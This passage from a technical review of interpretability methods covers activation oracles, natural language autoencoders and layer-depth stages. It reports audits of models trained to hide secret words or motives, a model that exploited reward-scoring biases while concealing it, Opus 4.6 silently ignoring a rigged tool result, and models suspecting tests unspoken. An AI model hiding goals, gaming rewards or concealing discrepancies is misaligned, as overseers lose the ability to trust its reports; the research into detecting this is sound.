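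where φ stands for the verbaliser's weights. This is the usual loss for predicting the next token, with activations in place of the text that produced them. Pan and colleagues read the target at layer 15 and inserted the activations at layer 0 of the verbaliser, which could learn what a layer-15 state means in that unusual place. In their comparisons it was 32.2 percentage points more accurate than linear probes and 38.2 points more accurate than earlier readers.

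### Activation oracles

Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025), in *Activation Oracles*, wanted a verbaliser that could answer questions unlike any in its training. They trained it on about a million examples from three sources:

| Task | Examples | What the oracle learns to produce |
|---|---|---|
| Context prediction | 600,000 | The words just before or after the tokens whose activations it receives |
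| Classification | 336,000 | Yes or no to questions such as "Is this statement true?" |
| Questions about instructions | 64,000 | Answers from the LatentQA dataset |

Context prediction needs no labels, so researchers can make as many examples as they like from web pages and chats. Training an oracle based on Qwen3-8B took 10 hours on one GPU.

The oracle's prompt names the layer the activations came from and contains one placeholder per activation, as in "Layer 18: ? ? ? Is this a positive sentiment?" After the oracle's second layer, Karvonen and colleagues add each activation v to the state h at its placeholder:

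$$h' = h + \lVert h \rVert\,\frac{v}{\lVert v \rVert}$$

The bars stand for the length of a vector. If h = (3, 4), its length is 5. Dividing an activation v = (0, 200) by its length gives (0, 1), so h′ = (3, 4) + 5 × (0, 1) = (3, 9). Every activation is therefore scaled to the same length as h before it is added, whatever layer it comes from, but the oracle loses any information in the activation's original length. When the researchers tried replacing h at this layer instead of adding to it, the lengths of the activations grew by a factor of 100,000 during training.

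The oracles were trained on activations from layers 25%, 50% and 75% of the way through the target model. On classification, they also worked at 33% and 66% but did much worse at 0% and 10%, either because early activations contain less of the relevant information or because the oracles had not been trained on them. For most other tests, the researchers used the middle layer, which worked better than the 75% layer for finding secrets.

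### Secrets the target learned to keep

The most demanding tests used fine-tuned target models, while the oracle was trained only on activations from the original model. In the Taboo test, each of 20 versions of Gemma-2-9B had learned to give hints about a secret word without saying it. The researchers sent the target the message "This is a demand, not a request. What is the word?" and gave the oracle the resulting activations with the question "What is the secret word in this text?"

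The oracle named the word 21% of the time, compared with 4% for the best earlier interpretability method. The word was not in the prompt, and the oracle had no list of candidates. Even with the list, an oracle that always gave the same word would be right for only one model in 20.

The oracle's accuracy depends on which activations it receives. In Taboo, the activation at the token that opens the assistant's turn worked better than those from the full prompt. For an oracle trained only on the LatentQA data, switching from the full prompt to this token raised accuracy from 4.4% to 21.6%. An auditor who did not know the secret could not check which position worked best.

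In another test, Llama-3.3-70B had learned to follow an encoded instruction in its prompt without revealing it. The oracle recovered the instruction 59% of the time, compared with 52% for the best interpretability baseline, but clever prompting of the target model worked better than either. An oracle could also succeed by recovering the encoded text and decoding it, so success is harder to interpret here than in the Taboo test.

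The oracle can also interpret the difference between two models' activations. Karvonen and colleagues gave the same request, for a joke about a barista and a quantum physicist, to an original model and a version fine-tuned on, for example, risky financial advice. They subtracted one set of activations from the other and asked the oracle to describe what was happening in the text. An auditing agent that used the oracle's answers scored about 2 out of 5, which means it identified the subject of the fine-tuning. A specialised method scored the same but needed tuning for each task. Higher scores required noticing that the model was misaligned, and most of these models showed almost no misalignment outside the subject of their fine-tuning.

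The oracles matched or beat the best interpretability method on all four auditing tasks, and the best method of any kind on three. More varied training data helped, with the full mixture giving the best result in 10 of 12 combinations of model and test. To separate variety from quantity, the researchers trained two oracles for Qwen3-8B on 400,000 examples each. The one whose mixture included context prediction did better on most tests, although it had fewer supervised questions and answers. Training on all one million examples improved results further. Variety mattered less on the secret-keeping tests, where an oracle trained on LatentQA data alone was already close to the best earlier interpretability methods.

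### Describing the input instead of the model

Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues (2025) argue in *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?* that a verbaliser can pass common tests without revealing anything about the target model beyond its input. Suppose the input mentions the United States and the question is what currency the country uses. The verbaliser could recover the words "United States" from the activation and supply "dollar" from its own training. The answer would be correct even if the target model had never represented the dollar.

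Given the original text and the question but no activations, Llama-3.1-8B was right 64% of the time across six kinds of fact that earlier studies had used. A LatentQA verbaliser built from the same model also scored 64%, and Patchscopes scored 38%. Ministral-8B scored 68% from the text alone, and its LatentQA verbaliser scored 61%.

They then trained a separate model to reconstruct the input from layer-15 activations, and had an ordinary Llama answer the questions from the reconstructed text. The Llama named currencies correctly 82% of the time, compared with 79% for the verbaliser, but did worse on two questions about athletes. A verbaliser could therefore do well on most of these questions by recovering the input text from the activations.

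These two experiments show that the benchmark cannot determine whether the verbaliser's answers come from the target's activations or from the verbaliser's own computation. They do not show that the verbaliser does not use the target's activations. When the verbaliser is a copy of the target, a copy given only the text can compute much the same activations. To separate the two sources, the target must have information that the verbaliser lacks.

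Li and colleagues therefore invented people and fine-tuned target models on their biographies. In one version, each person's tastes matched the stereotypes suggested by their name. In a second, the attributes were shuffled, and in a third, even the countries and foods were fictional. The table shows the LatentQA verbaliser's accuracy on two of the six attributes.

| What the target had learned | What the verbaliser had learned | Country | Favourite food |
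|---|---|---|---|
| Stereotyped biographies | No biographies | 72% | 19% |
| Shuffled biographies | No biographies | 3% | 3% |
| Fictional biographies | No biographies | 0% | 0% |
| Fictional biographies | Fictional biographies | 20% | 25% |
| No biographies | Fictional biographies | 12% | 45% |

The verbaliser could have guessed a country from the name, so the high score in the first row doesn't establish that it read the activations. When it read activations from the target with shuffled facts, its answers matched the original, stereotyped attributes better than the shuffled ones the target had learned. The last row is the strongest evidence against the verbaliser's faithfulness, because it supplied facts that it knew and the target did not, where a faithful reader should have found nothing. The last two rows used at most ten possible answers per attribute, so guessing accounts for part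 of these scores.

The verbaliser may not be the only cause of the low scores. In the fourth row's setting, a linear probe found the country only 18% of the time and the food 38%, so the facts were hard to read by another method too. The experiments also used models with 8 billion parameters and verbalisers trained much more narrowly than the later oracles.

Karvonen and colleagues repeated the shuffled test with their own version of the data. The untrained reader answered about 5% of the questions correctly, the full oracles for open models about 14%, and an oracle for Claude Haiku 3.5 35%. The input contained only the person's name, and the oracles had not learned the biographies, so the improvement must come from the activations. But the fine-tuned target models answered over 80% of the same open-ended questions correctly, so the open-model oracles missed most of what their targets could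 recall.

Taboo avoids the objection in the same way, because the secret word is neither in the input nor among the facts the oracle could associate with the input. These results show that verbalisers can convey what a target has learned, but Li and colleagues' results show that they often use other information instead. A correct answer alone is not enough to tell which source a verbaliser used.

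Most verbalisers also share the target's architecture and original weights. When Li and colleagues trained Ministral to read Llama's activations, its accuracy on the six kinds of fact ranged from 0 to 20%, compared with 41 to 84% when Llama read its own. *Can LLMs Introspect?* (2026) argues that this advantage comes from the shared representation and is not evidence of introspection, since a different model must first learn how the target's directions correspond to its own.

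### Hard to use, and somewhat improved

In March 2026, researchers who tried the released Qwen oracles on safety tasks reported that the oracles were hard to use. About half of the free-text answers were too vague to check. Others were specific but false, such as one that named letters in BANANA when the target model was working on a different arrangement problem.

Their clearest test held the text fixed and changed the target's state. They gave the target a complete problem, such as one giving the length and width of a pool, or the same problem without a necessary measurement. They took neutral phrases that occurred in both runs, such as "That means we only need to", and asked the oracle whether information was missing. It gave the same classification for both versions in 53 of 54 cases. In another test, an oracle given no activations sometimes revealed more about topics censored in China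 than one given them, which suggests that fine-tuning had loosened the model's censorship.

Bauer, De Schamphelaere and colleagues (2026), in *Building Better Activation Oracles*, replied with a new training recipe and a set of 11 tests called AObench. They thought the LatentQA questions were one cause of the vagueness, because the answers are often hard to retrieve from activations, so the questions reward guessing. To replace these questions, they have another model split the target's written reasoning in two and ask about the second part. The oracle receives activations from the first part only. The question should be hard to answer from the first part's text but plausibly answerable from its activations.

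The original recipe scored 0.244 on AObench, where guessing scores zero. Replacing the LatentQA questions raised the score to 0.310. The full recipe also used text written by the target model, read five neighbouring layers instead of one, and doubled the strength of the injected activations, which raised the score to 0.435. A score for avoiding false details rose from 68.8% to 84.6%. Bauer and colleagues call the gains in capability marginal, but they found the new oracles considerably easier to use.

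They also found that some poor results came from the scoring. On a test for sycophancy, which is telling users what they want to hear, the original oracle was right 50% of the time because it nearly always answered "No". The difference between its logits for "Yes" and "No" gave an AUROC of 0.83, so it did distinguish the cases.

The number of activations also matters. When asked why the target was about to change its approach, the original oracle scored 1.26 out of 5 with only the last activation and 2.10 with the last 50. The latter score was higher than Qwen3-8B's score from the full text. However, when Bauer and colleagues trained oracles narrowly on a set of reasoning tasks, the oracles never clearly beat linear probes.

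False answers remain common, and *Confidence and Calibration of Activation Oracles* (2026) points out that an oracle's plain-text answer does not indicate how certain it is. Bauer and colleagues suggest sampling ten answers to each question and keeping an answer only if at least 80% of the samples agree. In Taboo, this raised accuracy from 46.6% to 94.3%, but left an answer for only 19.4% of the items. Agreement does not show that an answer came from the activations, since an oracle could make the same guess from its own knowledge every time.

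If an activation oracle doesn't mention a concept, that is only weak evidence that the concept is absent from the activation. *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read* (2026) describes fine-tuned oracles that fail to mention particular concepts even when they are present.

*Training Language Models for Introspective Oversight* (2026) takes activations from every layer of Qwen3.6-27B and inserts each at the matching layer of the verbaliser, the model that answers questions about them. This should reduce the mismatch that arises when a layer receives activations from a different depth, but it does not settle whether the answers describe the target model or its input.

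### Controls for where an answer came from

The first comparison should be between the oracle and the same model given the full text and no activations. If the text-only model does equally well, the test provides no evidence that the activations added anything. The two should have comparable training, or a difference in performance may come from the fine-tuning. Bauer and colleagues once ran such a baseline and found similar performance, but they were too unsure of the experiment to treat it as strong evidence.

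Researchers should also ask the oracle the same question with no activations, and with activations from an unrelated prompt. If it still answers correctly, it probably got the answer from the question or its own memory. A stricter test uses activations taken at identical words in two different contexts, as in the pool test. The answers should differ when the target's states differ in the relevant way. AObench includes a test of this kind, and Bauer and colleagues report a substantial improvement on it. An oracle that passes may still be recovering text, because attention may have carried words from the earlier context into the activations.

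The best way to check whether the verbaliser is answering from its own memory is to use a target that has learned something the verbaliser has not, and also to test the reverse case. If the target has learned that Maria likes pizza and the verbaliser has learned that she likes soup, a faithful answer is "pizza". If only the verbaliser has learned about Maria, it should find no answer in the activation. Li and colleagues also propose using questions on which the two models disagree without special training, and checking whether the verbaliser's answer matches the target's.

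When researchers ask an oracle yes-or-no questions, they need to remove its bias toward one answer. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) tested whether a target believed it was under evaluation or in deployment by asking the oracle the question with the options in both orders and comparing the logits of the two answers.

Even an oracle that passes all these tests may report a conclusion that the target never reached. Anthropic gives the example of a target that represents several facts about a user but has not combined them into the conclusion that the user is Irish. An oracle could combine them itself, as an overly powerful probe could, and its answer would still depend on the activation. Showing that the target represents and uses the conclusion would again require intervening on the target. Researchers can also check a description without a list of questions,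 by trying to rebuild the original activation from its text.

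## Descriptions checked by rebuilding the activation

Verbalisers that answer questions learn from examples with known answers, but for most activations nobody knows the answer. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues at Anthropic (2026) avoided the need for known answers by training a second model to rebuild the activation from the verbaliser's text. They call the pair a natural language autoencoder. If the text carries no information about the activation, the rebuilt vector should be a poor match.

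### The round trip

The verbaliser is a copy of the target model, the one under study. Its prompt contains instructions and one special token. The activation, scaled to a fixed length, replaces that token's embedding, and the verbaliser writes four or five snippets of text. The reconstructor is another copy of the target, cut off after layer ℓ, the layer the activation came from. It processes the snippets inside a short fixed prompt, and a learned linear map turns its state at the last token into the rebuilt activation.

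Training minimises the average squared distance between the original and the rebuilt activation:

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathbb{E}_{h}\;\mathbb{E}_{z \sim V(h)}\big[\lVert h - R(z)\rVert^2\big]$$

V is the verbaliser, z the text it writes about h, and R(z) the activation that the reconstructor makes from z. All activations have length one, so only their direction matters. To put the loss on a scale, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues compare it with the error from always guessing the average activation h̄:

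$$\mathrm{FVE} = 1 - \frac{\mathcal{L}}{\mathbb{E}_h\,\lVert h - \bar h\rVert^2}$$

The fraction of variance explained (FVE) is 1 minus the reconstructor's mean squared error divided by the activations' mean squared distance from their average. Suppose there are two activations, (1, 0) and (0, 1). Their average is (0.5, 0.5), at a squared distance of 0.5 from each. If the reconstructor returns (0.96, 0.28) for the first and (0.28, 0.96) for the second, each squared error is 0.04² + 0.28² = 0.08, and the FVE is 1 − 0.08/0.5 = 0.84. If it returns (0.8, 0.6) and (0.6, 0.8), each squared error is 0.4 and the FVE is only 0.2, although both vectors still point in roughly the right direction.

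### Training the pair

An untrained copy of the target writes nonsense when it receives an activation in place of a word. In some early runs, the reconstructions improved while the text became gibberish. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore began with a warm start. They cut texts at random points and had Claude Opus 4.5 list the features that a language model would most need to predict what comes next. They trained the verbaliser to write this list from the activation at the cut, and the reconstructor to produce the activation from the list. This typically gave an FVE of 0.3 to 0.4. Claude received only the text, so the lists are guesses about the target's state.

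The second stage is reinforcement learning. For each activation, the verbaliser writes several descriptions, and each receives the reward −‖h − R(z)‖². If four descriptions give errors of 0.1, 0.2, 0.2 and 0.3, training makes the first more likely and the last less likely. In the same step, the reconstructor learns from these descriptions by ordinary regression. A penalty for drifting from the warm-start style helps keep the text readable, since the loss does not require the text to be readable or true. The FVE grows roughly with the logarithm of the number of steps, so each further gain takes longer than the last. The autoencoders for Claude Haiku 3.5, Haiku 4.5 and Opus 4.6 reached an FVE of 0.6 to 0.8.

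### Editing a planned rhyme

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues gave Opus 4.6 the first line of a couplet, "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", and the model wrote a second line ending in "rabbit". Earlier work at Anthropic had found that Haiku 3.5 represents possible rhymes before it starts the second line. The new descriptions were consistent with this. At the line break, before the model had written anything, the description repeatedly mentioned a rabbit, including as the likely last word. It also quoted text that was not in the prompt, such as a sentence about wearing a white jacket.

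They then edited this description, changing "rabbit" to "mouse", "habit" to "house" and "carrots" to "cheese". The reconstructor turned both versions into activations, and the difference between them, Δ = R(edited) − R(original), gave a steering direction. Subtracting cancels much of what the two versions share, including the invented details. They added this direction to the residual stream at the line break only:

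$$h \leftarrow h + \alpha\,\lVert h\rVert\,\frac{\Delta}{\lVert\Delta\rVert}$$

At strengths α of 0.5 or more, the model stopped rhyming with "rabbit", and "mouse" and "house" became the most common endings. The steering worked only about half the time, and some of the lines were garbled. Replacing the whole state with the one rebuilt from the edited text did not change Opus 4.6's rhyme. It consistently changed Haiku 3.5's rhyme, using an autoencoder trained at the layer where the earlier work had located the planning.

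Fraser-Taliente and colleagues point out that a vector built from text about mice might simply make the word "mouse" more likely anywhere. Their next experiment avoids this problem. The system prompt stated that even numbers earn a reward, the user asked for an odd number, and Opus 4.6 almost always gave an even one without mentioning the reward. They edited the descriptions so that even numbers were "penalized" instead of "rewarded". Steering with the difference between the vectors built from the original and edited descriptions made odd answers more common than steering with a random vector did, although the edit included no instruction to give an odd number.

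They take this as evidence that the description captures a belief the model holds before it chooses a number. Šekrst and Geld (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, prefer a weaker reading, in which the vector carries the content of the edit and the model responds as it would to a prompt with the same content. The state would then influence the choice, but it could be a representation of the instructions or a tendency towards certain outputs. The experiment doesn't distinguish between these possibilities. The behaviour is also fragile, and the researchers could not reproduce it through Anthropic's public interface.

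### The rigged calculator and the Russian replies

While auditing Opus 4.6 before its release, Anthropic's researchers noticed that the model sometimes ignored the output of its tools. In one test, a user asked the model to run code to solve a sum whose answer is 491. The researchers had rigged the tool to return 492. The model answered 491 and did not mention the conflict.

According to the descriptions, the model had worked out 491 before it called the tool and then used that stored answer. The researchers checked this with an attribution graph, which estimates how much each internal feature contributed to an output. Features for "ends in 91" were active while the model processed the question. When the model wrote its reply, it attended to the tool's result but more strongly to this early answer, which supports the claim that it used the stored answer. The descriptions also mentioned deception,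 but only at the token where the model gave its answer. The researchers therefore concluded that the model had registered the discrepancy there and had not planned to deceive, though the graph does not test this conclusion.

In another case, early versions of Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English messages in Russian or another language. The descriptions referred to the user as Russian well before the reply, and before the word "vodka" appeared in the message. The researchers therefore suspected faulty training data, and they later found examples in which someone had translated the prompt into English but left the response in the original language. They did not have to think of asking about the user's nationality, as they would have with an activation oracle.

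### Known answers and hidden codes

Case studies can succeed by chance, so Fraser-Taliente and colleagues also built five tests in which they knew something that the activation should contain. A grader reads the description and tries to recover the known fact. Scores rose during training for all three Claude models, but sometimes only slightly. On classification, for example, the score for Opus 4.6's autoencoder rose from 83% to 86%. A model given the original text would probably do well on all five tests, so the scores are mainly useful for comparing autoencoders.

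A verbaliser and reconstructor that train together could also develop a private code, for instance by using the order of the snippets to carry information. To test for this, the researchers paraphrased the descriptions, shuffled their parts or translated them into French before passing them to the reconstructor. These changes lowered the FVE only a little, and the drop did not grow during training. Shortening the descriptions to two or three sentences lowered the FVE much more, but shortening also removes information.

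Denamganaï (2026), in *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders*, tested whether a describer and its reconstructor share a private code by swapping reconstructors between two open models, Gemma and Qwen. The task was to tell a true account of a conversation from false ones. Gemma's reconstructor did as well with Qwen's descriptions as Qwen's own reconstructor did. With Gemma's descriptions, Gemma's reconstructor did better than Qwen's when the true account kept its original wording. So a describer and its reconstructor can develop some private conventions, but these don't explain most of the false claims in the descriptions.

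### How often the descriptions are wrong

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues had another model split the descriptions into claims about the input text and check each one. Claims about themes were accurate much more often than claims about details. For Opus 4.6, the accuracy was 64% for themes, 28% for named people or things, and 24% for other details. Most of the false claims were at least related to the text. For example, a description of a passage about Korean history cited a real chronicle that the passage did not mention. A claim that recurred in the descriptions of neighbouring tokens was more likely to be true. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore recommend reading for recurring themes and checking anything important by other means.

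They released *NLA Models*, a set of trained autoencoders for four open models. Lek, Xia and colleagues (2026) ran similar tests on these autoencoders in *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations*. One judge, given only the description, answered questions about the source text and chose its true continuation from ten candidates. A second judge, given the source text as well, checked each claim in the description.

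| Target model | Questions about the text answered correctly | True continuation chosen | Claims unsupported or contradicted by the text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 79.4% | 98.0% | 92.6% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 84.7% | 96.6% | 83.1% |
| Gemma-3-27B | 85.7% | 98.2% | 76.3% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 82.7% | 99.0% | 76.4% |

A description can thus be useful even when most of it is false. If a text is about a squat machine and the description mentions a treadmill, the reader still learns enough to pick the continuation about exercise. The last column may make descriptions look less accurate than they are, because a correct claim about what the model was about to write could count as unsupported when the text before that point does not contain it.

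The studies disagree about how training affects false claims. In the Claude models, their rate stayed roughly flat. When Lek and colleagues repeated the training on Qwen, Gemma and Apertus, false claims became more common as reconstruction improved. Zhang and Turner (2026), in *How robust are natural language autoencoders*, found a larger change on Qwen2.5-7B, where the share of accurate claims fell from 21% after the warm start to 7.6% at the end. These groups used different models, texts and judges, so the rate may have stayed flat because the Claude models are larger, or just because of how Anthropic measured it. None of the studies found that further training made normally initialised descriptions more accurate, although one would hope for this if the reconstruction error rewarded truth.

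### Why a good reconstruction can come with a false description

The most direct evidence comes from an experiment in which Zhang and Turner deliberately spoiled the warm start by training an autoencoder on false statements, written by Claude, that were loosely related to each text. By the end of reinforcement learning, its FVE was 0.68, compared with 0.70 for an autoencoder with a normal start, but only 0.7% of its claims were accurate, compared with 7.6%. The FVE may have stayed close to normal partly because Claude still quoted the last word of each text correctly. Earlier tests had found that the final paragraph of a description, which deals with the last token, affects reconstruction far more than the rest.

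The training removed some of what Claude had put in. When Zhang and Turner added a call to destroy Carthage to every example, the verbaliser dropped it within 100 steps. The sentence was the same for every activation, so it took up space without helping the reconstructor. False statements that vary with the text can help the reconstructor, so they remain after training.

Denamganaï proves a general version of this point. If the verbaliser swapped the words "doctor" and "lawyer" in every description, and the reconstructor swapped them back before rebuilding the activation, every rebuilt activation and reconstruction score would stay the same, but the swapped words would mislead a person reading the descriptions. A reconstruction score therefore cannot show that the words mean what a reader takes them to mean. The paraphrase and translation tests make such a wholesale swap unlikely, but they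 don't rule out descriptions that are wrong in their ordinary sense.

Claims about what a state does are even harder to check than claims about the text. Šekrst and Geld imagine a description that links a state to words like "sorry" and "unfortunately" and adds that the model is deciding to soften bad news. Those words alone may be enough to rebuild the activation, in which case the claim about softening bad news could be false or missing without affecting the score. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that deleting true claims hurt the reconstruction more than deleting false ones, but the effect was noisy, and they tested only claims about the input text. Nobody has shown that false claims about the model's reasoning lower the score.

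The score can also fail to reward a true statement. Lek and colleagues give an example with four equally likely activations, pointing up, down, left and right. If the activation points right, the description "horizontal" is true and rules out up and down. But left and right average to zero, so whichever single direction the reconstructor guesses, the expected squared error is 2, the same as with no description. Their method, Flow-NLA, gives the reconstructor a noisy copy of the activation and trains it to remove the noise using the description. If the noisy copy is about equally close to right and up, "horizontal" now helps the reconstructor choose right. Compared with their reruns of the standard training, Flow-NLA reduced the share of unsupported or contradicted claims from 84% to 72% for Qwen, from 78% to 61% for Gemma and from 81% to 73% for Apertus, while the descriptions stayed about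 as useful.

Denamganaï also measured how much a reader can do with the descriptions of the released models. For each of about 95 conversations, a language model wrote a short true account and up to eight rivals that changed one or two of its claims. A judge read the autoencoder's description and chose the account that fitted it. With Qwen's descriptions, the true account beat 61.5% of its rivals. With a description of some other conversation, it still beat 56.3%, because the wording of the accounts gives something away. The right description therefore closed only

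$$\frac{0.615 - 0.563}{1 - 0.563} = 12\%$$

of the distance to a perfect score. Gemma's descriptions closed about 25%, and the transcript itself 92 to 100%. The judge did much better when the rivals were accounts of other conversations. The descriptions are therefore good at showing which conversation an activation came from and poor at settling what happened in it.

Some of the detail may be missing from the activation, since each description covered a single token near the end of the conversation, and a linear probe on the same activation did little better. Missing information is a less likely explanation for the descriptions' failure in another test. Denamganaï gave the models multiple-choice questions with a hint in the prompt and checked whether removing the hint changed the answer. A linear probe could tell from the activation whether the hint had caused the answer, but the descriptions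 never mentioned the hint.

### Signs that a model suspects a test

A model may behave well in a safety test partly because it recognises the test, as Sonnet 4.5 seemed to in the blackmail scenario. Opus 4.6 sometimes writes that it seems to be in a test, and Fraser-Taliente and colleagues wanted to detect cases where it suspects this without writing it. They described the activations at 50 random tokens of each response and flagged the response if a grader found a reference to testing in any description.

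Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), a summary for general readers, reports that 16% of responses were flagged in a test of destructive actions during coding, though the model never said it suspected it was being tested. The rate was 26% on SWE-bench Verified, a set of programming problems, and under 1% in ordinary use of Claude. In the full study, more than 5% of responses were flagged in 10 of the 16 tests, and in 7 of those 10 the model never wrote that it suspected a test.

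These numbers can't be checked directly, because nobody can observe what the model believes. Asking it afterwards doesn't help much, since it may put the clues together only when asked, or answer dishonestly. The researchers instead checked whether the flags varied with conditions that should affect the model's belief that it is being tested. The flags were more common on tests than in real use. They became more common when the researchers steered the model towards representing a test, and less common when they steered it away. Rewriting the prompts of eleven tests to be more realistic lowered the rate or left it unchanged in every case, although several of the differences were within the noise.

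This shows that the descriptions track something related to testing. Šekrst and Geld object that a state representing a prompt's artificial style or a benchmark's format would respond to these changes in the same way. The grader counted one excerpt as awareness although it only described the text as consistent with the format of SWE-bench tasks. A model could recognise that format without concluding that it is being observed.

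The percentages also depend on an arbitrary rule that one description is enough to flag a response. If each description had an independent 0.1% chance of a false alarm, 50 descriptions would flag about 5% of all responses. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found a similar background rate of 4% in their company's own coding sessions, where both flagged conversations were about designing tests. The method can also miss suspicion that the model states openly. In the blackmail scenario, the model stated its suspicion of a test more often than the descriptions indicated it, because few of the 50 tokens were near the statement. The researchers advise using the rates only to compare tests or conditions.

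### Chalnev's version and the released autoencoders

Slava Chalnev independently developed almost the same method, as Fraser-Taliente and colleagues acknowledge, and was more cautious about it. Chalnev called the training signal cycle consistency, because an activation that is put into words and then rebuilt from them should match the original. The verbaliser described activations from the middle of Qwen3-8B, and its warm start used questions about activations and nearby words instead of summaries. The descriptions were specific enough to pick the right activation out of 1,000 in 95.7% of cases, but Chalnev thought they were mostly guesses about the surrounding text. For example, in a word problem where Alice gives away apples, one description had Sarah giving away marbles.

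Linear probes beat Chalnev's descriptions on all six yes-or-no properties tested. For sums with two-digit answers, the descriptions never gave the right answer, although a probe could read its first digit from the same activations every time. Even a correct answer would not have shown that the activation contained it, since the verbaliser could have calculated the sum itself. Chalnev concluded that a probe is the better choice whenever the question is known in advance. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues worked with much larger models and had audits to support their method, but they similarly advise treating descriptions as hypotheses.

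Blasi Núñez, Barmina and colleagues (2026) give evidence in *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders* that the descriptions depend on more than the input text. They used the released autoencoders on Taboo models, which are fine-tuned to hide a secret word. On neutral prompts that never mention the word, they subtracted the original model's activation from the fine-tuned model's and had the verbaliser describe the difference. For most of the fine-tuned models, some of the descriptions named the secret word. The result for one secret word, "book", is weak evidence because "book" appeared in the descriptions for every model.

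They also added and subtracted activations, as in "king" − "man" + "woman". At the position of the word itself, 80 to 87% of the descriptions named the expected fourth word, here "queen", and almost none named the subtracted word. The verbaliser therefore responds fairly systematically to directions, even for vectors unlike those it was trained on.

The method was less useful for finding out what fine-tuning had done to a model. On three models trained on harmful advice, an auditing agent that read the descriptions scored an average of 2.67 out of 5, compared with 3.18 for an agent with an activation oracle and 3.55 for the best specialised method. An agent that could only talk to the models scored 1.80. The descriptions usually opened with the genre and format of a text and mentioned its subject only in passing, and the agent tended to mistake the genre for the main finding.

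### One layer at a time

Each autoencoder covers a single layer, usually about two-thirds of the way through the model, and the choice of layer can determine what it reveals. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tested auditing agents on a version of Haiku 3.5 that had learned to exploit known biases in the system that scored its answers during training, and to hide that it did so. For example, it put chocolate in recipes because it had learned that the scoring system rewarded this. According to Anthropic, agents with an autoencoder found the hidden motive in 12 to 15% of attempts without access to the training data, compared with under 3% for agents with other tools. That autoencoder was trained on a layer just before the middle of the model. Autoencoders trained at the usual two-thirds depth revealed individual habits, such as adding chocolate, but never the motive behind them.

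The released autoencoder for Llama-3.3-70B covers one of the model's 80 layers, and covering more would take a lot of compute. For Gemma-3-27B, the reinforcement learning stage alone took a day and a half on 16 H100 GPUs, and raised the FVE at one layer from 0.38 to 0.71. Using a trained autoencoder is also slow, because it generates about 500 tokens for every activation. Describing every token of a 10,000-token transcript means generating about five million tokens, and Fraser-Taliente and colleagues consider the method impractical at roughly that scale.

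## What the layers do at different depths

What researchers find in a model can depend on the depth at which they read it. The Jacobian lens gives mostly noise in the first third of Claude Sonnet 4.5. In Haiku 3.5, researchers found a hidden motive using an autoencoder just before the middle of the model, but not using autoencoders at two-thirds depth. Several groups have tried to explain such differences by dividing the layers into stages that each do a different kind of work. If one of these divisions is right, a layer's role can be roughly labelled from its position alone.

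### Three proposed divisions

*The Remarkable Robustness of LLMs* (Lad, Gurnee and Tegmark, 2024) proposes four stages, based on a study of GPT-2, Pythia and Phi models with up to 6.9 billion parameters. In the first, detokenisation, the model combines word fragments and neighbouring words, so that the state at the end of "Barack Obama" can represent the person. Consistent with this, attention heads in the early layers attend more to the previous five tokens than later heads do.

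During the second stage, feature engineering, the model computes properties of the text that may be useful later. The evidence comes partly from older studies, in which probes for places and dates improved fastest in the first half of the model. Lad and colleagues also report that the logit lens shows little progress towards the final prediction at these depths. This is weaker evidence, because the logit lens can miss progress when later layers change the coordinates.

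Around the midpoint, the logit lens's predictions start to approach the model's final output. Lad and colleagues call this third stage prediction ensembling, because the next-token prediction seems to combine the outputs of many neurons. They found these neurons by multiplying each neuron's output vector by the unembedding, which gives one number per vocabulary token. A "prediction neuron" has a few very large positive numbers, so it raises the scores of a small set of tokens, while a "suppression neuron" has a few very large negative ones. Prediction neurons appear around the midpoint and are most common about 85% of the way through.

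In the last few layers, suppression neurons outnumber prediction neurons, and the MLP blocks make their largest changes to the residual stream. This is the fourth stage, residual sharpening, in which the model removes obsolete features. The name doesn't always fit, since in some Pythia models the decoded prediction becomes less certain in the final layers.

Queipo-de-Llano, Arroyo and colleagues (2025), in *Attention Sinks and Compression Valleys in LLMs*, divided a model's layers into three phases, which they call mix, compress and refine. In the early layers, heads spread their attention widely and mix information between tokens. Then the vector at the first token of the prompt suddenly becomes 1,000 to 10,000 times longer. Many heads now direct most of their attention to this token but copy almost nothing from it, so mixing largely stops. In the last layers, the vector lengths even out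 again, and heads attend to nearby tokens.

They measured compression by stacking the states of all tokens at one layer into a matrix X with singular values σ_j:

$$H(X) = -\sum_j p_j \log p_j, \qquad p_j = \frac{\sigma_j^2}{\sum_i \sigma_i^2}$$

Here p_j is the share of the total squared length that lies along the j-th main direction. The entropy H is low when one direction has nearly all of it. Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues proved that

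$$p_1 \ge \frac{c + \alpha}{c + 1}$$

where c is the squared length of the first token's vector divided by the summed squared lengths of the others, and α, between 0 and 1, measures how closely the others line up with it. If the first token has length 1,000 and 99 others have length 1, then c is about 10,100 and p₁ is at least 0.9999, even with α = 0.

In LLaMA3 8B, removing what the first layer's MLP block adds at the first token kept the entropy at 0.4 to 0.5 bits, when it would otherwise fall to 0.02. It also stopped any heads from fixing on the first token, which 85 to 100% of them normally do. The long vector therefore causes both patterns. But in the example above, the entropy is close to zero whatever the other 99 vectors contain, so a low value may justify calling the matrix compressed, but it does not show that the model has compressed what it represents at ordinary tokens.

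The third division comes from *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*. Gurnee and colleagues split Sonnet 4.5's layers into a sensory band that takes in the text, a workspace band where the Jacobian lens shows lasting abstract concepts, and a motor band that prepares the next token.

| Division | Stages and their approximate depth |
|---|---|
| Lad and colleagues | Detokenisation in the first few layers; feature engineering up to about 50%; prediction ensembling from there to about 90%; residual sharpening in the last few layers |
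| Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues | Mix, 0–20%; compress, 20–85%; refine, 85–100% |
| Gurnee and colleagues | Sensory, 0–38%; workspace, 38–92%; motor, 92–100% |

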